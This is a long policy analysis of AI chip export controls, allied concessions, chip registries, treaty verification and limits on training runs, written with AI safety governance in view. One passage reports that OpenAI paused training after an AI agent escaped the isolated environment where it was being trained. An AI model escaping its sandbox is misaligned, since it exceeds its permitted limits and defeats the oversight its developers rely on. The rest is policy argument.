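Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed principles for legislation two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also regards a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, according to a critic, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*

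These two views are compatible if the United States has a large enough lead to pause and still stay ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Chip controls could lengthen that time. If, for illustration, they added six months, the lead would be twelve months, and American labs that wanted to stay six months ahead could pause for six. If allied sales to China cancelled a third of the added time, the labs could pause for only four.

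This proposal requires denying access at every step, including access to finished chips, memory, machines, servicing and rented computing power, so it is the most exposed to allied concessions.

It also needs someone to use the time for safety, and the controls don't ensure that anyone will. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the isolated environment where it was training. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Much of that cost probably came from American competitors. Chip controls give a cautious American lab some protection from Chinese rivals but none from Anthropic or Google.

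### Registering and locating chips

Sastry and colleagues suggested a registry of AI chips, in which makers and resellers would report every transfer and auditors would check the records against an identifier on each chip. They thought it would be very difficult to build a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Chips from China's advanced factories, which are not secret, would still be missing from the registry if China had not joined it.

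The closest current legislation to this is the Chip Security Act, a US bill to detect chip smuggling. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

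The bill has become more flexible. A version from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required exported chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's March 2026 text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some mechanism that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, and regular audits at the buyer's site would be enough. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a smuggler who expects an audit can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

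The strictest option relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The signal can't travel faster than light, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That could be enough to show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Shanghai, but this timing check could not always tell which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in.

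The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the bill and has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, the feasibility objection now looks weak.

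Policy groups disagree about whether tracking chips is wise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the tracking feature. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that the tracking method protects privacy and that BIS could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips went.

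Congress may soon decide on these controls. In July, news reports said the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which also covers chip exports to China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for such measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

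The Chip Security Act would give safety regulators only a partial registry of chips, because it covers only those that go abroad. It would not record a cluster in Texas, where an American lab might train its most dangerous model, or Huawei chips that never leave China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, values the act for "denying our adversaries access to compute power", according to Capitol Releases. A safety regulator would also want to know about the computing power of companies that are not adversaries.

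Suppose Congress extended the registry to every American-designed chip. The share of new computing power it covered would be

coverage = registered ÷ (registered + unregistered)

By the previous section's estimates, Huawei's output in 2026 equals 1% to 3% of what American companies add, so coverage would be at least 97%. It would decline only if Chinese output grew faster than American output. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A regulator could know about 97% of the world's chips and still miss a training run large enough to be dangerous.

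### Verifying an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with AI limits. It sets three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are genuine. It assumes that governments strongly want an agreement, which is a large assumption in 2026.

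Locating chips begins at the factory. Inspectors who know how many processors a country has made and scrapped can work out how many it should be able to show them. A factory might under-report its output, so Sastry and colleagues suggest putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Memory and packaging records would provide another check, because a processor without high-bandwidth memory is of little use for AI.

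The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables at sites where operators claim to run existing models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring devices secure enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop, so verification requires people on site until then.

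Verification therefore relies on records and access, and some foreign involvement in Chinese factories could help. ASML's staff help install its machines in China and visit to maintain them. They aren't inspectors, and ASML would surely resist making them so, but the company knows roughly how many machines each customer has and which ones still work. A servicing ban would end those visits. For verification, it is also better that Chinese factories keep using ASML's machines, because a factory that replaced them with domestic ones would leave no foreign record.

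### A treaty that limits training

The MIRI draft shows what a full agreement would require. It bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to cover a run like the one for DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would give governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site and submit a register of the chips. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make, test and package processors and high-bandwidth memory. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring was impossible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not want such an agreement at present.

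Withholding machines could not enforce this limit on China. Even the lowest 2026 estimate puts Huawei's output at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour and a quarter if Huawei could connect them all and run them at half their rated speed. One per cent of them would take about five days. The Dutch delays and exemptions therefore make almost no difference to whether China could break the treaty. Only inspectors in China's factories and data centres could assure other countries that it was complying.

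The draft still includes export controls. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Even between members, each sale of these machines would need the unanimous approval of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly than chips because chips last a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. They worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

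The draft treaty would give the allied suppliers a new reason to bargain. ASML would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell a lithography machine to a Samsung factory that makes AI chips. The draft also restricts research that improves the manufacture of such chips, which is much of what ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix do. The Dutch government has worked hard to keep American officials from deciding what ASML may sell, so it would probably not accept Chinese officials in that role without a large concession. The drafters expect the council might admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", and the Dutch would presumably ask for a seat.

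### Limits on models instead of hardware

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on measurements of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

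Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, and a developer can track the score during training and stop when it reaches a limit.

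Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled on counting operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Perplexity only partly solves that problem. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

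OpenAI's proposal doesn't depend on ASML or SK Hynix as long as labs report honestly. But Constantin notes that it doesn't set the first limit or say who would check compliance. A lab that trains a model in secret won't publish the model's perplexity, and the most likely way to discover the model is to find the chips. Enforcing limits on models would therefore require much the same knowledge of hardware as a registry.

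### What each concession changes

The three kinds of concession that allies have won affect these proposals very differently.

| Proposal | Dutch delay on immersion machines | Japanese exemption from US equipment rules | South Korean plant licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing China | Adds processor capacity that lasts for years | Potentially more serious, if it helps CXMT make HBM | Little, since the plants make storage and ordinary memory |
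| Registering chips | More unregistered chips, once China has enough memory | More unregistered chips, possibly sooner | Almost none |
| Verifying an agreement | More factories to inspect, but with machines that ASML has on record | More memory output to account for | Slight help, because officials see what equipment arrives |
| Capping training runs | Almost none, since China can already exceed the cap | Almost none | Almost none |
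| Limiting perplexity | None, if labs report honestly | None, if labs report honestly | None, if labs report honestly |

The Japanese exemption could matter most because memory supply currently limits China's output of AI processors. Under the exemption, Japan's trade ministry (METI) decides which Japanese tools the Chinese memory maker CXMT may buy, so the damage depends on how strict its licensing is. The South Korean licences matter least, although they have caused some of the most heated disputes.

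### Do concessions erode a tool that safety will need?

Advocates of tighter controls say every exemption erodes an advantage that would be hard to rebuild. Most, like Moolenaar, are thinking of competition with China. Among safety researchers, Scher and colleagues come closest to this position. They warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more computing hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will ease. Selling lithography machines to China could ease one of those bottlenecks.

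The evidence so far is mixed. Allied exemptions let through a good deal of equipment, but that equipment adds little to China's output of AI processors unless China also has more memory.

The best answer to this is that bottlenecks change over time. The immersion machines that Chinese factories bought in 2023 and 2024 have far more capacity than Huawei can use today, and they will still be there if CXMT learns to make HBM in quantity. A concession that looks harmless today may prove harmful in 2029, when no government can take the machines back. This argument is persuasive for machines and memory tools, but much less so for the plant in Xi'an.

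### Do controls last longer when allies consent?

On the opposite view, bargaining makes controls durable. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, wants allies to settle export controls through consultation, and the Senate version of the MATCH Act describes a diplomatic agreement as the most sustainable route. Neither position is about AI safety, but the argument also applies there, because a safety agreement might have to last for decades, far longer than the five years the House version of the act would run.

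The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines is the best evidence that controls can last without a treaty when allies agree to them. It has held since 2019, through two changes of Dutch prime minister and two changes of US president. CoCom also lasted for forty years without a treaty. By contrast, BIS imposed the AI Diffusion Rule over allied protests and abandoned it within four months.

But controls can last a long time when they require little sacrifice, which may be why the allies kept these promises. ASML had no EUV business in China to lose. It would lose existing customers under a servicing ban, which the Dutch have not agreed to despite more than two years of requests. CoCom's members stayed partly because they could cheat.

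Supporters of consent can reply that safety governance needs kinds of help that Washington can't compel. An ally that has agreed to a rule is more likely to share customs records, investigate its own companies and lend engineers to an inspection team. Such help matters a great deal for verification but little for blocking a shipment, so the case for consent is stronger if the goal is an agreement with China than if the goal is to slow China down.

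### Is Washington the bigger problem?

Some critics think American inconsistency does more damage than anything the allies have asked for. The Institute for Progress makes part of this case when it warns about how many H200s Washington's rules could allow into China. Members of Congress who want to limit the administration's discretion also make part of it. They are trying to tighten restrictions while the Trump administration has been loosening some of them (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

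The figures on equipment sales and computing power support the critics. American toolmakers sold China far more equipment than the allied exemptions let through, and the chip sales Washington has approved could add more computing power than Huawei makes.

However, much of the American equipment probably went to factories that make ordinary chips, and Beijing has kept most of the H200s out. An H200 sold in 2026 will also be obsolete in a few years, while a lithography machine bought that year may by then have made chips for thousands of newer processors. If a safety agreement is ten years away, the allied sales could matter more.

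The critics' best reply is that American inconsistency also makes allied cooperation harder to secure. A Dutch minister asked to give up part of ASML's Chinese revenue can point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell chips in China. Washington also places no safety conditions on the largest buyers of AI chips, which are American companies. For anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI, that is a larger gap than any exemption for Japan or the Netherlands.

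### Do the controls damage trust?

A more fundamental objection is that the controls make a safety agreement with China harder to reach, however well the allies enforce them. China makes part of this argument itself. Chow reports that in July 2026 its embassy in Washington told the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising economic, trade and sci-tech issues", though this was a complaint about trade, which China has obvious commercial reasons to make. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises the safety problem more directly by asking how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

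Distrust would complicate verification. If American security specialists worry that attackers could exploit a tracking feature, Chinese officials have more reason to worry about one designed in the United States to enforce sanctions against their country. A location system that both sides might have accepted in a treaty could become unacceptable because Washington used it for export control first.

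Yet the Cold War suggests that an embargo doesn't rule out inspection. CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet Union the whole time the superpowers were negotiating their main nuclear treaties. In 1987, the year of the Toshiba scandal, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles as they left. Scher and colleagues base their draft on the same assumption, that verification can substitute for trust.

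The comparison has a weakness that favours the critics. CoCom mostly restricted machine tools and electronics, while the treaties limited missiles. The chip controls, by contrast, restrict the same hardware that a safety treaty would regulate. China could reasonably suspect that a cap on training was another way to preserve the American lead, especially if American companies kept most of the world's chips.

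The controls could still help bring China into an agreement, because the MIRI draft offers members access to chips and permission to make them. China would have less reason to accept that offer if it could already get or make the chips it wants despite the controls. The US government would also have to be able to lift the restrictions when China joined. That would be difficult if Congress had written them into law, and the Senate version of the MATCH Act has no end date.

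## Could cooperation be arranged at a lower cost to safety?

The United States and its allies could probably reduce the harm to safety without a new treaty, mainly by giving Chinese factories less time to stockpile before a control takes effect. A servicing ban would be harder to arrange. No existing arrangement compensates the companies that would lose Chinese customers or protects other industries from Chinese retaliation.

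### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement can't do it

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each then controls those goods under its own law. Every addition needs unanimous support, so Russia, as a member, can block the addition of any chipmaking machine. The other members can't easily remove Russia, because that would also need Russia's consent.

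Russia's departure would solve only part of the problem. Wassenaar leaves each government to decide its own licences, whereas a CoCom member could block another member's sale. Even if the Netherlands and Japan both listed a machine, one could approve a sale that the other had refused. Taiwan and Singapore, which both make chips, are not members of Wassenaar. Allen and Goldston judge the existing regimes too slow and inflexible for targeted controls like the American ones on China.

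### Paying for alignment with market access

BIS tried a different approach on 6 September 2024, with a new rule creating a system for controls that some allies share but no international regime has adopted. The law firm Covington describes the rule in *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to export the listed items anywhere in the world, unless the destination country controls the same items to an equivalent technical standard. For countries that don't, BIS presumes that it will approve licences for most Wassenaar members other than Russia and refuse them for China, and it judges the rest case by case.

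Countries qualify item by item. The table summarises the main entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), as they stood on 17 September 2024.

| Items | Countries that qualified |
|---|---|
| Certain dry etching machines, electron microscopes for imaging chips, technology for the newest transistor design, quantum computers | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom |
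| Cryogenic coolers for quantum equipment | Finland, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
| EUV masks, metal 3D printers, some silicon and germanium materials | Finland, Italy, United Kingdom |

BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the destinations eligible for the exception eleven days after publishing the rule, according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The Netherlands and South Korea did not qualify for anything.

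The rule improves on the bargains of 2023 because any government that adopts the standard gets the exemption, which leaves little to haggle over. But the exemption offers little to the countries that matter most. Without it, a Dutch or South Korean buyer needs only a licence that BIS expects to approve, so qualifying just saves some paperwork and waiting.

The benefit also goes to the wrong companies. It helps laboratories and chip factories that import American goods, while the cost of a control on China falls on companies that export machines. The December 2024 exemption was worth more to ASML and Tokyo Electron because it let them supply China without an American licence, but it in effect compensated allies by allowing the sales to China that Washington wants to reduce.

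The equivalence test also has a weakness, because it compares technical standards and a country could copy the American wording but then approve most applications.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

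The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, along with the European Union, Germany and Greece (Stratfor, *EU, U.S., China*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington the same week he was lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). His reasons for signing were largely economic. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) mentions financing for AI, high-tech jobs and the country's leading position in chips.

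In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to work together on infrastructure, investment security and minerals, to reduce "excessive dependencies", and to resist dumping. It never mentions export controls. It comes closest in a sentence about cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each government with its own policy, so the Dutch could sign it without conceding anything about ASML.

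The declaration doesn't mention AI safety either. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential but sets no tests or limits for them. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes a companion statement, which 35 countries signed in June, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

A second agreement, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, goes a little further on technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including Japan and South Korea. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the means of producing them, and planned five working groups. But *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that the text creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from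 the Chinese news site Guancha, adds that there is no common control list. The Guancha article also cites a *Financial Times* report that the Netherlands was expected to sign within days, although some EU governments feared that Washington's rules were too broad.

Membership has not given countries much protection from American controls. Singapore signed on 15 November, and four days later a new American rule required licences for advanced chips going there because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought the risk of diversion was high. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

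American technology is an uncertain reward in other ways. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says members will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. Yet in June, the month of the Washington summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). If the Netherlands gave up sales to China in exchange for American technology, it could later lose access to that technology too.

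In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of the initiative, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Pax Silica includes nearly every government that would have to agree on chipmaking controls. But so far these governments have used it to discuss what they want to build together, which is much easier than agreeing on what to stop selling.

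### A smaller successor to CoCom

Kevin Wolf, who ran export-control policy at the Commerce Department under President Obama, and the researcher Emily Weinstein argued in 2022 for a new control regime among close allies. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) urge Washington to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

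A workable group for controlling chipmaking equipment might need only the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. Its members would gain assurance that their companies' foreign rivals faced the same limits. Tokyo Electron, for example, would lose less by giving up a Chinese customer if it knew that no foreign rival would take the order.

A common list of controlled items could have prevented the 2023 mismatch between Dutch and Japanese controls on immersion lithography machines. It might also have settled whether to restrict Carl Zeiss's optical components, which Germany was reluctant to do.

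But in a small group that decides by consensus, every member still has a veto, and each one is harder to do without. The members would also need to agree on what the controls are for. CoCom's governments argued about the length of the control list, but they all regarded the Soviet military as a threat. The Netherlands has accepted controls that it can justify by military risk and has resisted broader ones. Allen and Goldston point out that cooperation depends on legal powers, willingness and enforcement capacity, and a new committee would not supply the last two.

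### Sharing the cost of lost sales

The Senate version of the MATCH Act and the American ambassador's 2023 proposal to the WTO on security measures both imply compensation, but neither provides money.

A direct scheme might be surprisingly cheap. Allied exemptions let through perhaps $3.6 billion of extra sales to listed Chinese companies in 2024. If the toolmakers kept 35% of that as profit (an assumed margin), replacing it would cost

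$3.6 billion × 0.35 ≈ $1.3 billion a year

The United States awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion for its factories in Texas, so it could afford the payment, especially if other governments shared it. Compensation for a servicing ban would be an additional cost.

The politics would be harder, because American toolmakers have lost sales to the same customers and would ask why Congress was paying their competitors. Payments based on past sales would also give the most money to the companies that had sold the most to listed Chinese buyers, and any company expecting such a scheme would have a reason to increase those sales before it began.

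Paying toolmakers would not protect other industries, such as carmakers, from Chinese retaliation. A shared reserve of minerals and basic chips would do more to protect them. Securing minerals is the one part of the bargain that Pax Silica seems well suited to provide. Norway joined partly to help diversify mineral supplies, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). But new mines and refineries take years to open, and China could retaliate within days.

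### Ending the rush before a deadline

If every supplier's controls started on the same day, Chinese buyers could not turn to whichever country acted last. The MATCH Act would do something similar by giving all allied suppliers one deadline. But buyers would know the deadline at least 150 days ahead, which would give them time to stockpile.

Governments can act much faster. BIS put its September 2024 controls on etching machines into effect the day it published them. It gave exporters sixty days to comply only for quantum items going to friendly countries. The Dutch controls on ASML's older immersion machines took effect the next day.

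Even so, short notice did little good in the Dutch case, because Washington had claimed authority over those machines eleven months earlier and Chinese factories had plenty of time to order them. Buyers respond to the first credible news of a control, which usually appears in the press long before a government publishes a rule.

A temporary cap would deal with stockpiling better than secrecy would. Once talks began, each supplier government could require licences for the machines under discussion and approve deliveries only at the customer's usual rate. In the earlier invented example, the supplier would keep its normal $200 million for the quarter but lose the extra $200 million from stockpiling. BIS already limits the quantity of equipment that South Korean plants in China may receive, so its officials have some experience with such limits.

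A cap in early 2023 could have reduced the surge in Chinese purchases before the Dutch and Japanese controls, and a cap on HBM in mid-2024 could have limited the stockpile that Huawei later drew on.

Suppliers would resist losing the profitable last months before a control takes effect, because time is the concession they have most often won. If Washington took those months away, their governments would probably ask for something else, such as compensation. That would still be better for safety, because paying ASML wouldn't increase China's capacity to make chips.

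### Joint licensing and inspection

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require an international council's approval for every sale of machines for making AI chips. The House version of the MATCH Act addresses the same problem unilaterally, by letting American officials review how allies use their licensing discretion.

Either could have narrowed the gap that opened after 2022 between allied and American sales to listed Chinese companies. Joint licensing would mostly benefit companies whose governments already refuse such sales, because those companies would lose fewer orders to foreign competitors.

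The Dutch government would be unlikely to hand its licensing decisions to a committee. Companies would also object, because licence applications name customers and describe their factories. ASML would not want to share that information with the Japanese government, which also protects the interests of its competitor Nikon.

Chipmaking countries could adopt a less demanding arrangement, modeled on the Australia Group, and keep their own licensing systems. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts materials for chemical and biological weapons, expects a member to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. Under the same rule, chipmaking countries could still make different decisions, but a government that wanted to supply what another had refused to sell would have to tell its partners first.

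Joint inspection would help with end-use controls. Dutch, Japanese and American officials could share the results of factory visits, or visit together. They would still need China's permission to enter, and China has little reason to help enforce rules against its own companies.

### A role for suppliers in verification

A supplier could also contribute to safety by staying in China. Sastry and colleagues suggested putting instruments on chipmaking equipment so that inspectors could check a factory's output. Only the equipment's maker could easily install them.

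Under an agreement to limit AI development, ASML might keep servicing Chinese machines on condition that it reported how many were working and roughly how much they produced. ASML would keep its service revenue, and the Dutch government might gain a seat on a council like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. Washington and The Hague could then both benefit from an arrangement on servicing, the subject of their longest-running dispute.

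Having ASML maintain machines in Chinese factories and report on what its engineers see would not have prevented any of the past leaks, because reporting controls nothing by itself. It would also conflict with the aim of slowing China, since well-maintained machines make more chips. Chinese factories might reasonably regard a reporting engineer as a spy and turn to domestic technicians instead. ASML would also be informing on its paying customers, which gives it little incentive to be candid. The idea makes sense only as part of an agreement China has accepted, with independent inspectors to check the company's reports.

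### Would suppliers accept a safety rule more readily?

No supplier government appears to have faced a request to restrict chipmaking equipment for the sake of AI safety, so the evidence is indirect.

The Netherlands and Japan already prefer rules that don't name China, so a rule that actually treated countries alike would probably suit them better than the present arrangement. It might also reduce the risk of retaliation, because Beijing would find it harder to punish the Dutch for adopting a rule that also bound American companies. Guancha reports that after the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI and called for all sides to work together on AI governance.

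Neutral wording alone has achieved little, though. China objected to Japan's 2023 controls even though they were worded neutrally, and allied governments protested the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule because it treated them unequally.

If a supplier's government believed in the danger, it could gain more from joining controls that were sincerely meant for safety. The June statement on AI suggests that many governments in Pax Silica currently care more about growth. But the statement is weak evidence of their views on chip controls, since a government can oppose strict rules for AI companies and still want to know where the largest computing clusters are.

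The bigger obstacle is that a universal rule could cost suppliers more. A worldwide limit on AI chip production would reduce ASML's sales in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where it now earns most of its money. It would hurt SK Hynix even more, because the company sells most of its HBM to Nvidia.

A universal duty to report sales would burden allied suppliers far less than a universal cap. Foundries have sent BIS quarterly reports on certain AI chip customers since January 2025, and this does not seem to have caused a dispute as serious as the one over servicing. The Dutch and South Korean governments would therefore probably accept universal reporting without asking for much in return, but they would bargain hard over a cap, even if they agreed with its purpose.
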